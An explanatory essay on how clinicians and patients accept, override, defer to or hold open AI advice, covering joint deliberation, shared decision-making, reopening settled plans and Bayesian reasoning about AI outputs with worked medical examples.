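# Deciding together with AI advisers: when to accept, override or defer, and what hidden reasoning changes

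## Accepting, overriding and deferring: the basic notions

In AI-advised decision-making, an AI system assesses a case or recommends an action, while a person makes the decision and is responsible for it. Radiologists read scans with such systems, parole boards receive computed forecasts of reoffending, and people type worrying symptoms into a chatbot before they ring a doctor. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and lawyers have written about how far the person should go along with the output, but they use "trust", "rely", "follow" and "defer" loosely, often with different meanings.

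A clinician has examined a patient and looked at the scan, and she thinks the disease she was looking for is probably absent. An AI system has analysed the same scan, and its output is "disease present", which she doubts. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) open *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* with almost the same situation. They caution that calling this a disagreement means that the output and the clinician's view conflict, not that the system is a full agent with opinions of its own.

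The system here is an adviser, meaning a person or AI system that recommends an option or states a judgment but does not make the decision. The clinician is a co-decider, someone who takes part in the decision and whom others can ask to answer for it. The patient is also a co-decider if the two decide together. Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, note that research had typically treated advice as a recommendation of which option to choose. They also examined three other kinds: a recommendation against an option, information about the options, and a recommendation on how to decide. "Disease present" is closest to information, because it concerns the patient's condition and leaves open what to do about it.

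### Four responses to one piece of advice

To accept advice is to adopt it because one judges it right after weighing it with one's own reasons. To defer is to adopt it because of its source, in place of one's own judgment. If the clinician changes her entry to "disease present", she may have done either, and the patient's file would look the same in both cases. She accepted the advice if she went back to the scan, noticed a faint shadow that she had taken for a blood vessel, connected it with something the patient told her, and concluded that the disease is there. She deferred if she went back, saw nothing new and still read the scan as normal, but entered the system's verdict because it has a better record than she has on scans of this type.

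Accepting advice and deferring to it differ in what sustains the belief. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defines deference as forming and sustaining a belief on the basis that someone, usually someone else, believes it. Advice that merely prompts a person to see the reasons for herself does not count, because the reasons then sustain the belief. A simple test is to ask what would happen to the clinician's diagnosis if she learned in the afternoon that the system had been faulty all morning. If she had deferred, the diagnosis would lose its support, but if she had accepted the advice because of the shadow on the scan, it would mostly survive, since the shadow is still there.

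Hills (2013) makes the same distinction in *Moral Testimony*, a survey of why philosophers find it odd to take moral claims on trust. One of her examples is a shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because somebody told him that this is right. He does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. According to Hills, he lacks the abilities to follow an explanation of why the claim is true, to give the explanation in his own words, and to reach the right conclusion in a similar case. The two clinicians would differ in the same abilities, since only one of them could show a colleague where the disease is. This does not make deferring a fault. Hills takes it as agreed that trusting others on non-moral matters is fine, other things being equal, and she reports Markovits's argument that a patient who takes a medicine because the doctor recommends it is acting on a good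 reason.

Some cases fall between accepting and deferring. The clinician might treat the output as strong evidence, weigh it alongside her examination findings, and conclude that the disease is probably present although she still cannot see it. By the definitions above, she has accepted the advice, because she took her own findings into account and they could have changed her conclusion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, recommends roughly this treatment of AI outputs but calls it a form of deference. This difference in terminology is harmless as long as one keeps track of whether the person's own reasons can still affect the conclusion.

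Studies of how people use AI advice mostly cannot see the distinction, because they record what people do. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines a person's level of reliance as

γ = Pr[a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H]

where a is the final choice, y_AI the system's recommendation and y_H the human one. In words, it is the probability that the person ends up with the system's answer, given that the two answers differed. Both versions of our clinician add the same amount to γ. The measure also leaves out every case in which person and system agreed from the start, and those are not innocent either: *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work on which agreement with an AI system's conclusion can make people look less closely at its reasoning. That paper also keeps trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, apart from reliance, which is a matter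 of whether people act on the advice. A clinician can distrust a system and act on its output anyway, for instance because she fears having to explain later why she did not.

To override advice is to decide against it after considering it. The clinician overrides the system if she looks at the scan again, concludes that the shadow is a vessel, and records the scan as normal. If she never opens the system's report, she has not overridden it. The EU's AI Act also distinguishes the two. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the person who oversees a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. An override can also be based on very little. A clinician who glances at the output and rejects it because she never believes these systems is judging the advice by its source, much as a deferring clinician does,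 except that she rejects it.

The remaining response is to hold the decision open. The clinician can order another test, ask a colleague to read the scan, or suspend judgment and see how the patient does. Under a proposal by Kempt and Nagel, which Pozzi and colleagues discuss, another physician resolves the matter whenever the system's diagnosis does not match that of the physician in charge. Pozzi and colleagues think that people need not always overcome such disagreements, because the clinician and the system may both be wrong, or each may be partly right. In those cases it would be a mistake to choose between their two answers, which a clinician who considers only accepting or overriding tends to miss.

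Holding the question open can be dangerous, however. Pozzi and colleagues put the mortality of untreated pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, as high as 30%. A clinician can suspend belief about whether the disease is present, but she cannot suspend action in the same way, because the patient goes untreated while waiting for another test. She therefore has to justify waiting over treating now.

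### A single choice and a standing policy

So far the clinician has faced one output about one patient. A hospital faces thousands, and it has to decide in advance how its staff will use the system. Choosing a policy is different from deciding a single case, and a person can approach the two differently. A radiologist might conclude, on good evidence, that she does best by adopting the system's output on a certain kind of scan without further thought. She then defers on each scan, but she has accepted the policy of deferring for her own reasons. Conversely, someone whose policy is to weigh every output may defer one night because she is too tired to trust her own eyes.

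*Beyond AI advice* (2026) offers a way to measure the difference using signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell signals from noise. Its model uses a hit rate, which is how often people follow correct AI advice, and a false alarm rate, which is how often they follow incorrect advice. Both rates depend on people's general tendency to take advice, whatever its quality, and on their ability to tell good advice from bad. Telling people to "trust the system more" acts on the tendency. If it does nothing else, they will follow more of the correct advice and more of the incorrect advice. To raise hits without raising false alarms, people have to get better at telling good advice from bad in each case.

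Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, call a standard sequence of interactions with a system a "use pattern". Their simulation allows five:

1. Always accept. The user adopts whatever the system recommends, without further consideration.
2. Accept if the system is confident, otherwise ignore it and work the case alone.
3. Accept if the system is confident, otherwise consider its recommendation and explanation before judging.
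4. Accept if the system is confident, otherwise decide alone and then review the advice.
5. Decide first, and consult the system only when unsure.

"Accept" in this list means the same as "defer" above, because the output goes through without anyone weighing it. In the familiar picture, the user reads the recommendation and the explanation and then decides. This is the third pattern with the confidence threshold set so high that no output passes automatically.

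If the hospital always accepts the system's output, our clinician's doubt makes no difference. If it accepts only confident outputs, the result depends on how sure the system was. If she decides first and consults the system only when unsure, her doubt would lead her to consult it, but a colleague who felt certain that the scan was normal would never see the system's different reading and so could not override it. The order of events also matters. Lehner and Yeo assume that people who see the recommendation before forming a view drift towards it, and they do not include this effect in the patterns where the user works the case first.

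In Lehner and Yeo's simulations, the benefit of the same AI system varies considerably with how it is used. Their running example is radiologists looking for cancer, with outcomes scored relative to a clinician working unaided. Automatically accepting every reading gave an average gain of about 0.04. Automatically accepting only confident readings, with the clinician deciding the rest alone, gave about 0.08 when the clinician and the system tended to differ on the same cases. A variant that never automatically accepted a negative reading gave about 0.07. It also nearly eliminated cancers that a clinician missed because of the system, which are the errors most likely to lead to a lawsuit. Lehner and Yeo chose the settings for illustration, so the figures don't predict what a real hospital would gain, but they do suggest that it is hard to judge whether to use an AI system without considering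 how it will be used.

Lehner and Yeo also note that deferring is a tricky notion in practice. A clinician may read the system's explanation and make what she believes is her own judgment. If the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, reviewers can still find that she would have got it right if she had paid less attention to the system, and conclude that she deferred. Accepting bad advice and deferring to it are hard for an outsider to tell apart afterwards.

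Law and regulation cover both single choices and policies. The power that Article 14 gives the human overseer applies "in any particular situation", so it protects the single choice. The article also sets a fixed policy for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Except in some policing and border uses, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This policy holds the decision open even when the overseer feels sure.

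### Advice about facts and advice about action

People who agree completely on a diagnosis can still disagree about whether to treat it. Pozzi and colleagues construct an example with the help of clinical experts. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease arrives at the emergency department short of breath, and a scan shows a small clot in one of the lung's smaller arteries. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. The physician, Dr Parker, agrees that there is a clot but prefers to give no treatment and watch the patient closely. Anticoagulants would help prevent further clots but raise the risk of a bleed, clinical guidelines leave room for discretion, and the patient is worried about bleeding after bad experiences with these drugs.

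More data could narrow the gap, for instance by showing how often patients like this one bleed, but could not close it. Somebody still has to judge how bad a major bleed would be compared with an untreated clot, and a patient who dreads one more than the other has a say in that judgment. Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a natural measure for a diagnostic system but fits treatment recommendations less well. A treatment recommendation can't be checked against the facts as directly as a diagnosis can be checked against the disease. A good diagnostic record is therefore a much stronger reason to defer to a system's diagnosis than to its treatment recommendation.

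Howell's distinctions about moral advice help show what someone who defers on treatment takes on trust, because they also apply to medical choices that depend on what matters to a patient. Sometimes the adviser simply knows more of the facts, and Howell finds little wrong with deferring. Sometimes the adviser works out what follows from values the person already holds, like a priest who knows how his parishioner ranks honesty and respect for parents. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, and more so if the person cannot tell which values went into the answer. It is most troubling when the person takes over a value she did not have before. A bare recommendation of "full dose" could involve any of these, and Dr Parker cannot tell which.

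People can also act on advice without believing it. Howell's example is a man who wears the shirt his wife picks without forming an opinion on whether it looks best. Our clinician might start treatment while still thinking the disease is probably absent, because missing it would be much worse than treating unnecessarily. She has let the output raise her estimate a little, then judged for herself that the risk of not treating is too high, so she has not deferred on the diagnosis. How large the rise must be before treatment makes sense can be calculated (see "How much advice should change a decision").

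Questions of fact and action are partly mixed, though, because a diagnosis can already include some weighing of harms before the clinician sees it. A system that reports a disease as "present" or "absent" usually needs a cut-off, and whoever sets it decides how many false alarms to tolerate for each missed disease. For this reason, Lehner and Yeo let users set separate thresholds for automatically accepting positive and negative readings.

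### Inspectable systems

A system is inspectable when the people relying on it can find out which considerations produced its advice. The clinician would like to know whether "disease present" came from the shadow on the scan, the patient's age or some quirk of the scanner. US law sets a similar condition for exempting certain software from regulation as a medical device. The software is exempt only if it is meant to let clinicians "independently review the basis" of its recommendations and so rely primarily on their own judgment, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the FDA, the American medicines and devices regulator. (Software that analyses scans is a device in any case.) The FDA recommends that makers describe the required inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, and that the output flag missing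 or unexpected values for the patient at hand. Much of this describes the system in general, so a clinician could read all of it and still not know what it was about this patient that led to this output. The FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Whether a system is inspectable thus depends partly on who is using it and how much time they have. Written reasons from a system do not guarantee that it is inspectable, because they may differ from what produced the answer. There are several kinds of opacity, with different remedies ("What is lost when the adviser's reasoning cannot be inspected").

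The clinician with the doubtful scan needs to know when each of the four responses is right, and what changes if no one can find out why the system's output was "disease present".

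## Deliberating together when conclusions can be reopened

The clinician with the doubtful scan probably won't decide everything by herself. If the patient has the disease, someone has to choose a treatment, and the patient has at least as much at stake in that choice as the clinician does. Philosophers call it joint deliberation when people work out together what to do. Accepting, overriding or deferring to an AI system's advice is then one step in a continuing conversation between the clinician and the patient. If they agree on a plan at ten and a blood test comes back at noon, the result can give them reason to undo it.

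### Reasons that count for both people

*Deciding Together* (Westlund, 2009) describes joint deliberation as a special kind of shared cooperative activity, in which people jointly accept considerations as reasons for them as a pair or group. Suppose the patient plays the violin, and the more effective drug can numb the fingers. At first this is his reason to avoid the drug. It becomes what Westlund calls a "reason-for-us" once he and the doctor both treat it as counting against the drug in their decision. According to Westlund, a concern for mutuality guides what each is ready to accept. Each wants the other's grounds for accepting the reason to fit a relationship in which they care about one another, and not only about what they can get from one another. A doctor who took the violin into account merely to get a signature on the consent form would fall short of this mutuality, even if the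 patient never noticed.

De Kenessey (2017), in *Joint Practical Deliberation*, relies less on the relationship. He starts with one person deciding alone, who has options and reasons and has to settle on something, and asks what it would take for several people to do the same thing together without giving up their rationality or autonomy. Part of his answer is a constraint on shared reasons. A fact p is a shared reason for an action only if it gives each participant a reason to prefer that action, and for two people its weight w is limited as follows:

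w_shared(p) ≤ min(w₁(p), w₂(p))

A fact cannot weigh more in the joint decision than it does for the participant to whom it matters least. The doctor's wish to recruit one more patient for her clinical trial therefore does not count unless the patient has reason to want that too. The constraint looks too strict if applied mechanically to medicine, because numb fingers are worse for the violinist than for his doctor. The result is sensible only if her role gives her reason to weigh his fingers about as heavily as he does. De Kenessey also assumes, without defending it, that the weights of reasons can be compared across people.

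De Kenessey's account is more useful on how joint decisions begin and end. In what he calls propose-and-ratify, nothing is settled until the other person explicitly agrees. In propose-and-challenge, a proposal takes effect unless someone raises a convincing objection, which is faster but gives more power to whoever makes the proposal. An AI output that goes into the patient's record unless somebody changes it works much like the second method. But De Kenessey also requires the person with the last word to consider objections in good faith and drop the proposal if one succeeds, which a pre-filled field in a form cannot do. People can retract a joint decision by either method, whichever one they used to make it. For example, a doctor needs the patient's explicit agreement to begin a treatment, but the patient can usually end it just by saying so.

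### When to reopen a settled plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman has developed accounts of what it means to share a plan and when someone should reconsider one. On his account, two people share an intention to do something if each intends that they do it, each intends that they do it through both their intentions and detailed plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Their reasons can differ. The doctor may favour a treatment because of the trial data and the patient because it lets him stay at home, and they can still share the intention to start it on Thursday.

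In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future when they could decide everything at the last moment. One answer is that they may have little time to deliberate when the moment comes. The other is that people have to coordinate, with themselves and with others. Plans would help with neither if people kept reopening them, so Bratman treats leaving a plan alone as the normal case. He contrasts this with Donald Davidson's remark that an intention is like an "interim report" on what seems best given what one now believes. If an intention were only that, every change in belief would reopen the plan.

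Bratman describes a man who has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. He has to reconsider if he learns that he cannot get to the theatre, but not if he learns of another reason to go. The difficult cases are in between, as when the tickets cost more than he expected or he hears of a string quartet playing nearby. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if he would change his mind and the gain would outweigh the effort of thinking again, which Bratman calls a "would-change/worth-it" case.

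But he cannot be sure which case he is in until he has done some of the thinking. Bratman replies that people mostly do not deliberate about whether to deliberate, and would get "hopelessly tangled up" if they regularly tried. They rely on habits of noticing problems, which Bratman judges by their long-run results. So someone can reasonably carry out a plan that she would have dropped had she reconsidered it. This is easy to accept about theatre tickets, but harder for a patient who suffers because his doctor, relying on generally good habits, missed something. That is a reason for doctors to rely less on habit when the stakes are high.

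One way to do so is to decide beforehand what would reopen the plan. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, proposed this for artificial agents. In their design, a filter discards options incompatible with the agent's existing plans, and an override mechanism sets the conditions under which the agent considers such an option anyway. If the mechanism is too sensitive, the plans no longer save any deliberation, and if it is not sensitive enough, the agent carries on despite important changes. A doctor and a patient can set similar conditions in a minute or two by agreeing that treatment will start on Thursday unless the kidney test comes back above a certain value or the patient develops a fever.

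### Shared decision-making in medicine

Medicine's models of deciding together are known as shared decision-making. In *AI and shared decision-making*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues (2026) describe it as particularly appropriate when there are two or more medically reasonable choices, but say doctors often neglect it, usually for lack of time or training. Charles, Gafni and Whelan gave the best-known conditions in 1997. At least two people take part, the doctor and the patient. Both share information, both take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment, and they agree on which treatment to carry out. A doctor who explains the options well and then leaves the patient to pick one has done her part in sharing information, but she hasn't taken steps to build a consensus.

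Glyn Elwyn and his colleagues turned the idea into a guide for consultations called the three-talk model. In team talk, the doctor explains that there is a choice, offers support in making it and asks about the patient's goals. In option talk, the doctor and patient compare the alternatives and their risks. In decision talk, they make a choice that reflects the patient's informed preferences. They can move back and forth between the three. The violinist might mention his violin only when he hears about numb fingers, and the conversation would then return from options to goals.

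An AI system that ranks treatments can interfere with this even if its facts are right. McDougall (2019) argues this in *Computer knows best?*, using the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments using a patient's records, published research and training by specialists at a New York cancer centre. It coloured recommended options green, options to consider amber and options it did not recommend red. In McDougall's account, the ranking aimed at the longest possible life. Some patients want that, but others would give up some months for better ones, and the ranking was made without asking patients which they preferred. McDougall objects that the system's values were the same for everybody and essentially hidden, so doctors and patients could mistake the top of the list for the medically correct answer. The ranking thus built in a choice between length and quality of life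 that the patient should have made.

Suppose treatment A gives a patient 30 months on average and treatment B gives 24, but A leaves him exhausted throughout. Treatment A ranks first on survival alone. But if he values a month of exhaustion at 0.7 of an ordinary month, A is worth 30 × 0.7 = 21 ordinary months to him, and B ranks first. The two tie at 0.8, so the ranking depends on whether he values an exhausted month at more or less than that, which only he can say.

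Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, revisit the debate between McDougall and Ezio Di Nucci over this argument. McDougall anticipates the objection that a ranked list is only advice, so doctor and patient can read it, discuss what the patient cares about, and choose the amber option. She answers that the patient's values should drive the ranking from the beginning, because otherwise he can only react to an order that someone else's values produced. How much this matters in practice is an empirical question about how strongly the order sways people. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, worries about AI systems that frame people's choices for them, but even he points out that framing effects are less common than popular books suggest. McDougall's complaint that the values were hidden does not depend on this, because a patient cannot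 ask to reopen a weighting that he does not know about.

Her remedy is "value-flexible" design, in which the system ranks the options by each patient's values. This does not obviously require anyone to see inside the system. Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine* that shared decision-making can survive the use of systems nobody can follow, and that before demanding explanations one should ask what they are for and whether something else would serve the same purpose. In the example above, the patient needs to know that the list is ranked by survival, and he needs a way to change the ranking. A label and a slider would do much to meet both needs. Whether he also needs to know why the system expects 30 months is a separate question (see "What is lost when the adviser's reasoning cannot be inspected").

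### Keeping each response open to revision

In revisable deliberation, people can reopen options, evidence, weights and provisional conclusions when they have a reason to. What this requires of them depends on how they respond to advice. Someone who accepts advice should treat the conclusion as provisional and keep track of what it is based on. The clinician who accepted "disease present" because she noticed a faint shadow should write down that she saw the shadow. If a colleague later shows her that it is a vessel, she will then know which conclusion to look at again, which she couldn't learn from a note that said only "diagnosis confirmed".

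If she overrides the system, she should give a reason that someone else could answer. A colleague can check the scan if she says "The shadow continues into the next three images, as a vessel would," but can't do much with "I don't believe these programs." The same goes for patients. If a man refuses a drug because his brother bled badly on it, the doctor may be able to tell him that his brother was also taking something else. He may still refuse, as he is entitled to, but he will have considered the doctor's answer.

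A decision to defer is the hardest kind to keep open to revision. A clinician who defers has no reasons of her own that new evidence could undermine, so she may not notice when the system's verdict has become doubtful. She therefore has to state in advance what would reopen the decision. For example, she might follow the system's reading unless the output flags missing data, the patient has a metal implant, or his symptoms get worse within 48 hours. This applies the override mechanism of Bratman and colleagues to a person. The conditions should be easy to check, because people often defer to save time, and elaborate checks would use up the time saved.

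There should also be a limit on how long a decision stays open. "Let's wait and see" should come with a date and some idea of what the people deciding hope to see by then. The patient should agree to both, since he goes untreated in the meantime.

### What reopening costs

A simple stopping rule follows from Bratman's analysis: people should reopen a settled decision only if new information could change what they do and the possible improvement is worth the delay. In symbols, they should reopen it if

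p × g > c

where p is the probability that reconsidering would change the act, g is how much better the new act would be, and c is the cost of reconsidering, including any harm that occurs in the meantime. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a further test would change the treatment, and the change would be worth 20 days of good health. The test is then worth two days on average. The doctor should order it if waiting for the result costs the patient half a day, but not if it costs him three. If every possible result would lead to the same treatment, p is zero and the test cannot improve the decision, however serious the disease. The next section, "How much advice should change a decision", deals with estimating such quantities.

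The rule addresses the worry that revisable deliberation would never end. An AI adviser makes this worry more pressing, because somebody who dislikes a chatbot's answer can easily rephrase the question until they get one they prefer. But a different answer to the same facts shows at most that the chatbot's answers depend on the phrasing, which is a reason to rely on it less. It adds no new information about the patient. Co-deciders can also agree to stop. De Kenessey describes two friends shopping for a barbecue, one of whom wants two packages of rolls and the other four. They buy three, because neither thinks the question is worth more time. Splitting the difference works for rolls but is riskier for treatments, since half of a dose that one adviser recommends and the other rejects may cause the side effects without the benefit.

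In an emergency, c rises by the minute, so most deliberation has to happen before or after. De Kenessey gives the example of firefighters at a burning building, who need a plan quickly more than they need the best one. One of them says who takes which floor, and the others go unless they see a problem. Similarly, a clinician who suspects a pulmonary embolism can start treatment while keeping the diagnosis open. She can do this because she can stop the drug later, although she cannot undo a bleed it has already caused.

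When a decision is irreversible, people have to reconsider it before they act. A surgeon and a patient can discuss an amputation beforehand, but once it is done they can only revise what comes next. Catching a mistake in time is therefore unusually valuable, so a doubt about the amputation justifies more delay than the same doubt about a course of tablets. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, since a tumour may spread while they talk. They have to compare what they lose by acting too early with what they lose by acting too late, and include the second loss in c.

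The rule applies to reconsidering a decision, not to explaining it. A patient who does not understand why he is taking a drug should get another explanation even if it has no chance of changing the prescription. The rule also requires someone to estimate p, which should not be left to the doctor alone, because a doctor who is sure of herself will think it close to zero. It helps if the two of them have already agreed on conditions for reopening the decision, because the patient can then point to the fever without first having to persuade her that it matters.

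### Whether an AI system can take part

So far the system has only advised people who deliberate with each other, but some researchers give it a larger role. *AI-Supported Shared Decision-Making (AI-SDM)* (As'ad, Faran and Joharji, 2025) proposes a three-way deliberation between clinician, patient and AI outputs. The system would explain its predictions in plain language and adjust the explanation when the patient raises a concern, for example by comparing the options again with more attention to those that avoid surgery. The paper illustrates the proposal with an invented stroke case and has no data on how it works in practice.

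Such a system could reasonably be called a co-deliberator. *What is collective deliberation?* describes it as shared reasoning, within a broader joint activity, about questions that call for argument. A system that can state a consideration, respond to an objection and change its recommendation as a result does much of what a colleague does in a case conference. It may do some of this better, since it won't take offence when a junior doctor contradicts it. Participants may also not need feelings about one another, since colleagues who dislike each other still deliberate together.

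The case against treating an AI system as a partner in deliberation rests on what people do besides exchanging arguments. On Westlund's account, each party cares that the other's reasons reflect mutual and non-instrumental concern, and there is little basis for attributing such a concern to current systems. De Kenessey's account is less demanding about relationships, but a joint decision still binds those who make it. If the doctor agrees to phone on Friday and does not, the patient can complain to her. The system has no plans of its own that a decision could bind in this way. De Kenessey also requires that shared reasons be reasons for every participant, and it is unclear what it would mean for the violinist's fingers to give the system a reason to prefer one drug.

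The second argument is stronger on who makes the decision, and the first on who can contribute to the reasoning. A system can contribute to the reasoning, including by raising objections that change the outcome, without being a party to the joint decision, which makes it an adviser in the sense used here. A radiologist who gives a second opinion over the phone and never meets the patient may have a similar role, except that people can later ask her to answer for what she said. As'ad and colleagues take a position close to this one, calling the system a "reasoning facilitator" and leaving the decision to clinician and patient.

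An adviser doesn't have to recommend anything, either. Koralus thinks people face a dilemma between being overwhelmed by complicated choices and letting AI systems steer them, even if the systems leave every option available. He proposes that AI should help people inquire for themselves, as Socrates did, by asking questions that move their thinking along. Such a system might ask the violinist what he would most hate to lose before showing him any list, which would also partly meet McDougall's objection. It could still steer him by choosing which questions to ask.

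### Evidence on deliberating with AI

For *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), Ma, Zheng and colleagues built a system that discusses its disagreements with the user. They observed that people usually agree with part of a recommendation, but the interface lets them only accept or reject all of it. Their framework breaks a decision into dimensions, such as an applicant's academic record and research ability. The person and the system each state how much each dimension should raise or lower the overall estimate, and give evidence. They then discuss the dimensions where they differ, and either can update their opinion before the person makes the final prediction. A specialised prediction model supplies the system's estimates, and a large language model conducts the conversation.

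Ma and colleagues recruited people online who had been admitted to at least one graduate programme, and asked them to read applicants' profiles and predict their chances of admission. They compared the deliberating system with a conventional assistant that explains its recommendation and with people working alone. They chose to include hard cases, on which both people and the model were right only about 50 to 55% of the time. Participants predicted more accurately with the deliberating system than with the conventional assistant, and were better at relying on the advice only when it was right.

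Ma and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it supports a fairly narrow conclusion. They expect deliberation to be most useful when a case is hard for both sides, and think it may be unnecessary when one side is very good at the task, so the result is weak evidence about a doctor using a far more accurate system. The framework also has people spell out their own views, shows them where the disagreement lies, and lets them argue about it. Because the study compares whole assistants, we can't tell which of these changes helped. And a discussion that made people better at forecasting admissions might not help the violinist work out what he wants.

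Evidence from actual medical decisions is thin. Giorgetti and colleagues searched three databases for work on AI and shared decision-making and screened 927 records. Their results section reports on 78 studies, though the abstract says 66. Thirty were conceptual papers, 18 were reviews, and 20 were observational studies, mostly about the attitudes of doctors and patients. Only six were experiments. Almost half of all the studies did not specify the kind of AI. The main risks the researchers identify are failures of communication, neglect of patients' preferences and a lack of patient involvement in design. They also expect AI to save time, clarify options and help align recommendations with individual values. Given the mix of studies, these risks and benefits are mainly informed expectations. One of the more concrete findings comes from Ben Hmido and colleagues, who asked people who had had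 bowel surgery about a system that makes predictions for the surgeon during an operation. The patients saw it as an adviser, not a leader, and wanted surgeons to be able to depart from its recommendations.

People may also want something other than agreement from an adviser. In the study behind *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 participants from the US and the UK filled in a questionnaire about their values and then considered eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For a participant who put family first, one adviser would recommend keeping the family time because being present matters. Another would recommend the same choice because it leaves the participant free for a bigger job offer later. The third would recommend the promotion because the extra money is a way of caring for the children.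 Participants chose the third adviser, which shared their reasons but not their decision, in 40% of selections. This was about ten percentage points more than the adviser that shared only their decision, and about eight more than the one that shared both.

This fits the idea that people consult an adviser to deliberate. An argument for the other option that starts from what someone already cares about helps her make up her mind, or test a conclusion before acting on it. But the researchers inferred each participant's "decision" from the questionnaire by assuming that the higher-ranked value favoured a certain option. A devoted father may think that he should take the promotion. The adviser that supposedly disagreed with him would then have recommended the option he already favoured, so one cannot conclude from the 40% that people like to hear the opposite of their own view.

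When participants then considered using the same advisers for new, hypothetical tasks, their preference for the adviser that shared only its reasons weakened. The balance shifted by about 13 percentage points towards the adviser that shared both its reasons and its decision, though no adviser was consistently the favourite. Participants also turned down all three advisers more often as the adviser's role grew, from 12% of choices when the task was to consult one to 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. One possible explanation is that people can reconsider advice after reading it, whereas an adviser that acts for them may already have sent the message. The study did not test this, and some of those who refused may have disliked the idea of a machine writing to their friends.

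## How much advice should change a decision

Applying the rule for reopening a settled decision requires estimating how likely new information is to change what people do. The clinician with the doubtful scan can estimate this from four numbers. Suppose 10% of patients sent for this scan have the disease, and something she noticed while examining this patient raises his risk to 30%. The system detects the disease in 90% of patients who have it and clears 80% of those who don't. Its output for this patient is "disease present".

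Of 1,000 patients with the same finding as this one, about 300 would have the disease, and the system would flag 270 of them. It would also wrongly flag 140 of the 700 patients without the disease. So 270 of the 410 flagged patients, or 66%, would have the disease.

The general method is Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise a probability when they get new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

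odds after the output = odds before × L, where L = Pr(flagged | disease) / Pr(flagged | no disease)

Here L, the likelihood ratio, is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The odds before were 3 to 7, so the new odds are 3/7 × 4.5, or about 1.93, which is a probability of 66% again. L measures how strong the output is as evidence, whatever the clinician thought beforehand. If the output had been "disease absent", L would have been 0.1/0.8, and the risk would have dropped from 30% to about 5%.

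This calculation assumes that her finding and the system's output are independent given the patient's condition. That means the system is just as likely to flag a diseased patient who has the finding as one who doesn't, and the same is true for healthy patients. This is plausible if she made the finding by touch and the system used only the scan.

### Evidence that counts twice

Now suppose that her finding was an abnormal blood value, and that the system processed the patient's blood results along with the scan. In the extreme case, its output already reflects all the information about the disease in the blood value. The finding then adds nothing to the output, so she has to start from the base rate of 10%, not from 30%. Of 1,000 patients sent for the scan, the system flags 90 of the 100 who have the disease and 180 of the 900 who don't. The risk for a flagged patient is 90 out of 270, or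 33%.

The clinician and the adviser have used the same information here, so their evidence overlaps. If she starts from 30% and multiplies the odds by 4.5, she counts the blood value twice, once in her own estimate and once in the adviser's output. She gets 66% when the right figure is 33%. If treating a healthy patient is exactly as bad as failing to treat a sick one, she should treat only when the disease is more likely than not, so the mistake leads her to treat a patient she should not treat.

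She can check for overlap before learning who was ill. If her finding and the output are independent, the system should flag about 41% of the patients who have the finding (the 410 out of 1,000 above). If the system already fully accounts for the finding, it must flag about 90% of them for the 30% and the 33% to both be right. When a system flags nearly everyone with a certain blood value, a flag on such a patient adds little information beyond the blood value itself.

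Most real cases lie between these extremes. The output alone puts the odds of disease at 1 to 2, so her finding makes the disease more likely than not only if it more than doubles the odds once she knows the output. On its own, the finding nearly quadrupled them. A hospital with good records can check how many flagged patients with the finding turned out to have the disease. Otherwise the clinician has to know what information the system used, which is one reason to want an inspectable system (see "What is lost when the adviser's reasoning cannot be inspected").

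Suppose her finding, which the system had no access to, had instead lowered the risk from 10% to 3%. Of 1,000 such patients, 30 have the disease and the system flags 27 of them, but it also flags 194 of the 970 healthy ones. Only 27 of the 221 flagged patients, or 12%, have the disease. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, she should override the system, even though it is right for about 80% of patients like this one. It is right that often because it correctly clears most of the healthy patients, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how far to believe a positive output for someone who was very unlikely to have the disease.

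| The clinician's finding | Risk before the output | After "disease present" | After "disease absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the risk, and the system has not used it | 30% | 66% | 5% |
| Raises the risk, and the system has fully used it | 30% | 33% | 1% |
| Lowers the risk, and the system has not used it | 3% | 12% | 0.4% |
| Lowers the risk, and the system has fully used it | 3% | 33% | 1% |

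### The point at which treatment makes sense

The costs of the two possible errors are rarely equal. Let M be the cost of missing the disease, meaning how much worse off a sick patient is without treatment than with it. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is p, not treating has an expected cost of p × M, and treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Treatment is the better choice when

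p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F / (F + M)

If missing the disease is as bad as treating unnecessarily, the threshold for treatment is 50%. If missing it is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and if it is nine times as bad, 10%. At a threshold of 10%, the clinician should treat a patient whose risk is 12%, even though he very probably doesn't have the disease. Unnecessary treatment is worse for a patient who dreads the side effects, so his threshold is higher, and one built into the system may not suit him.

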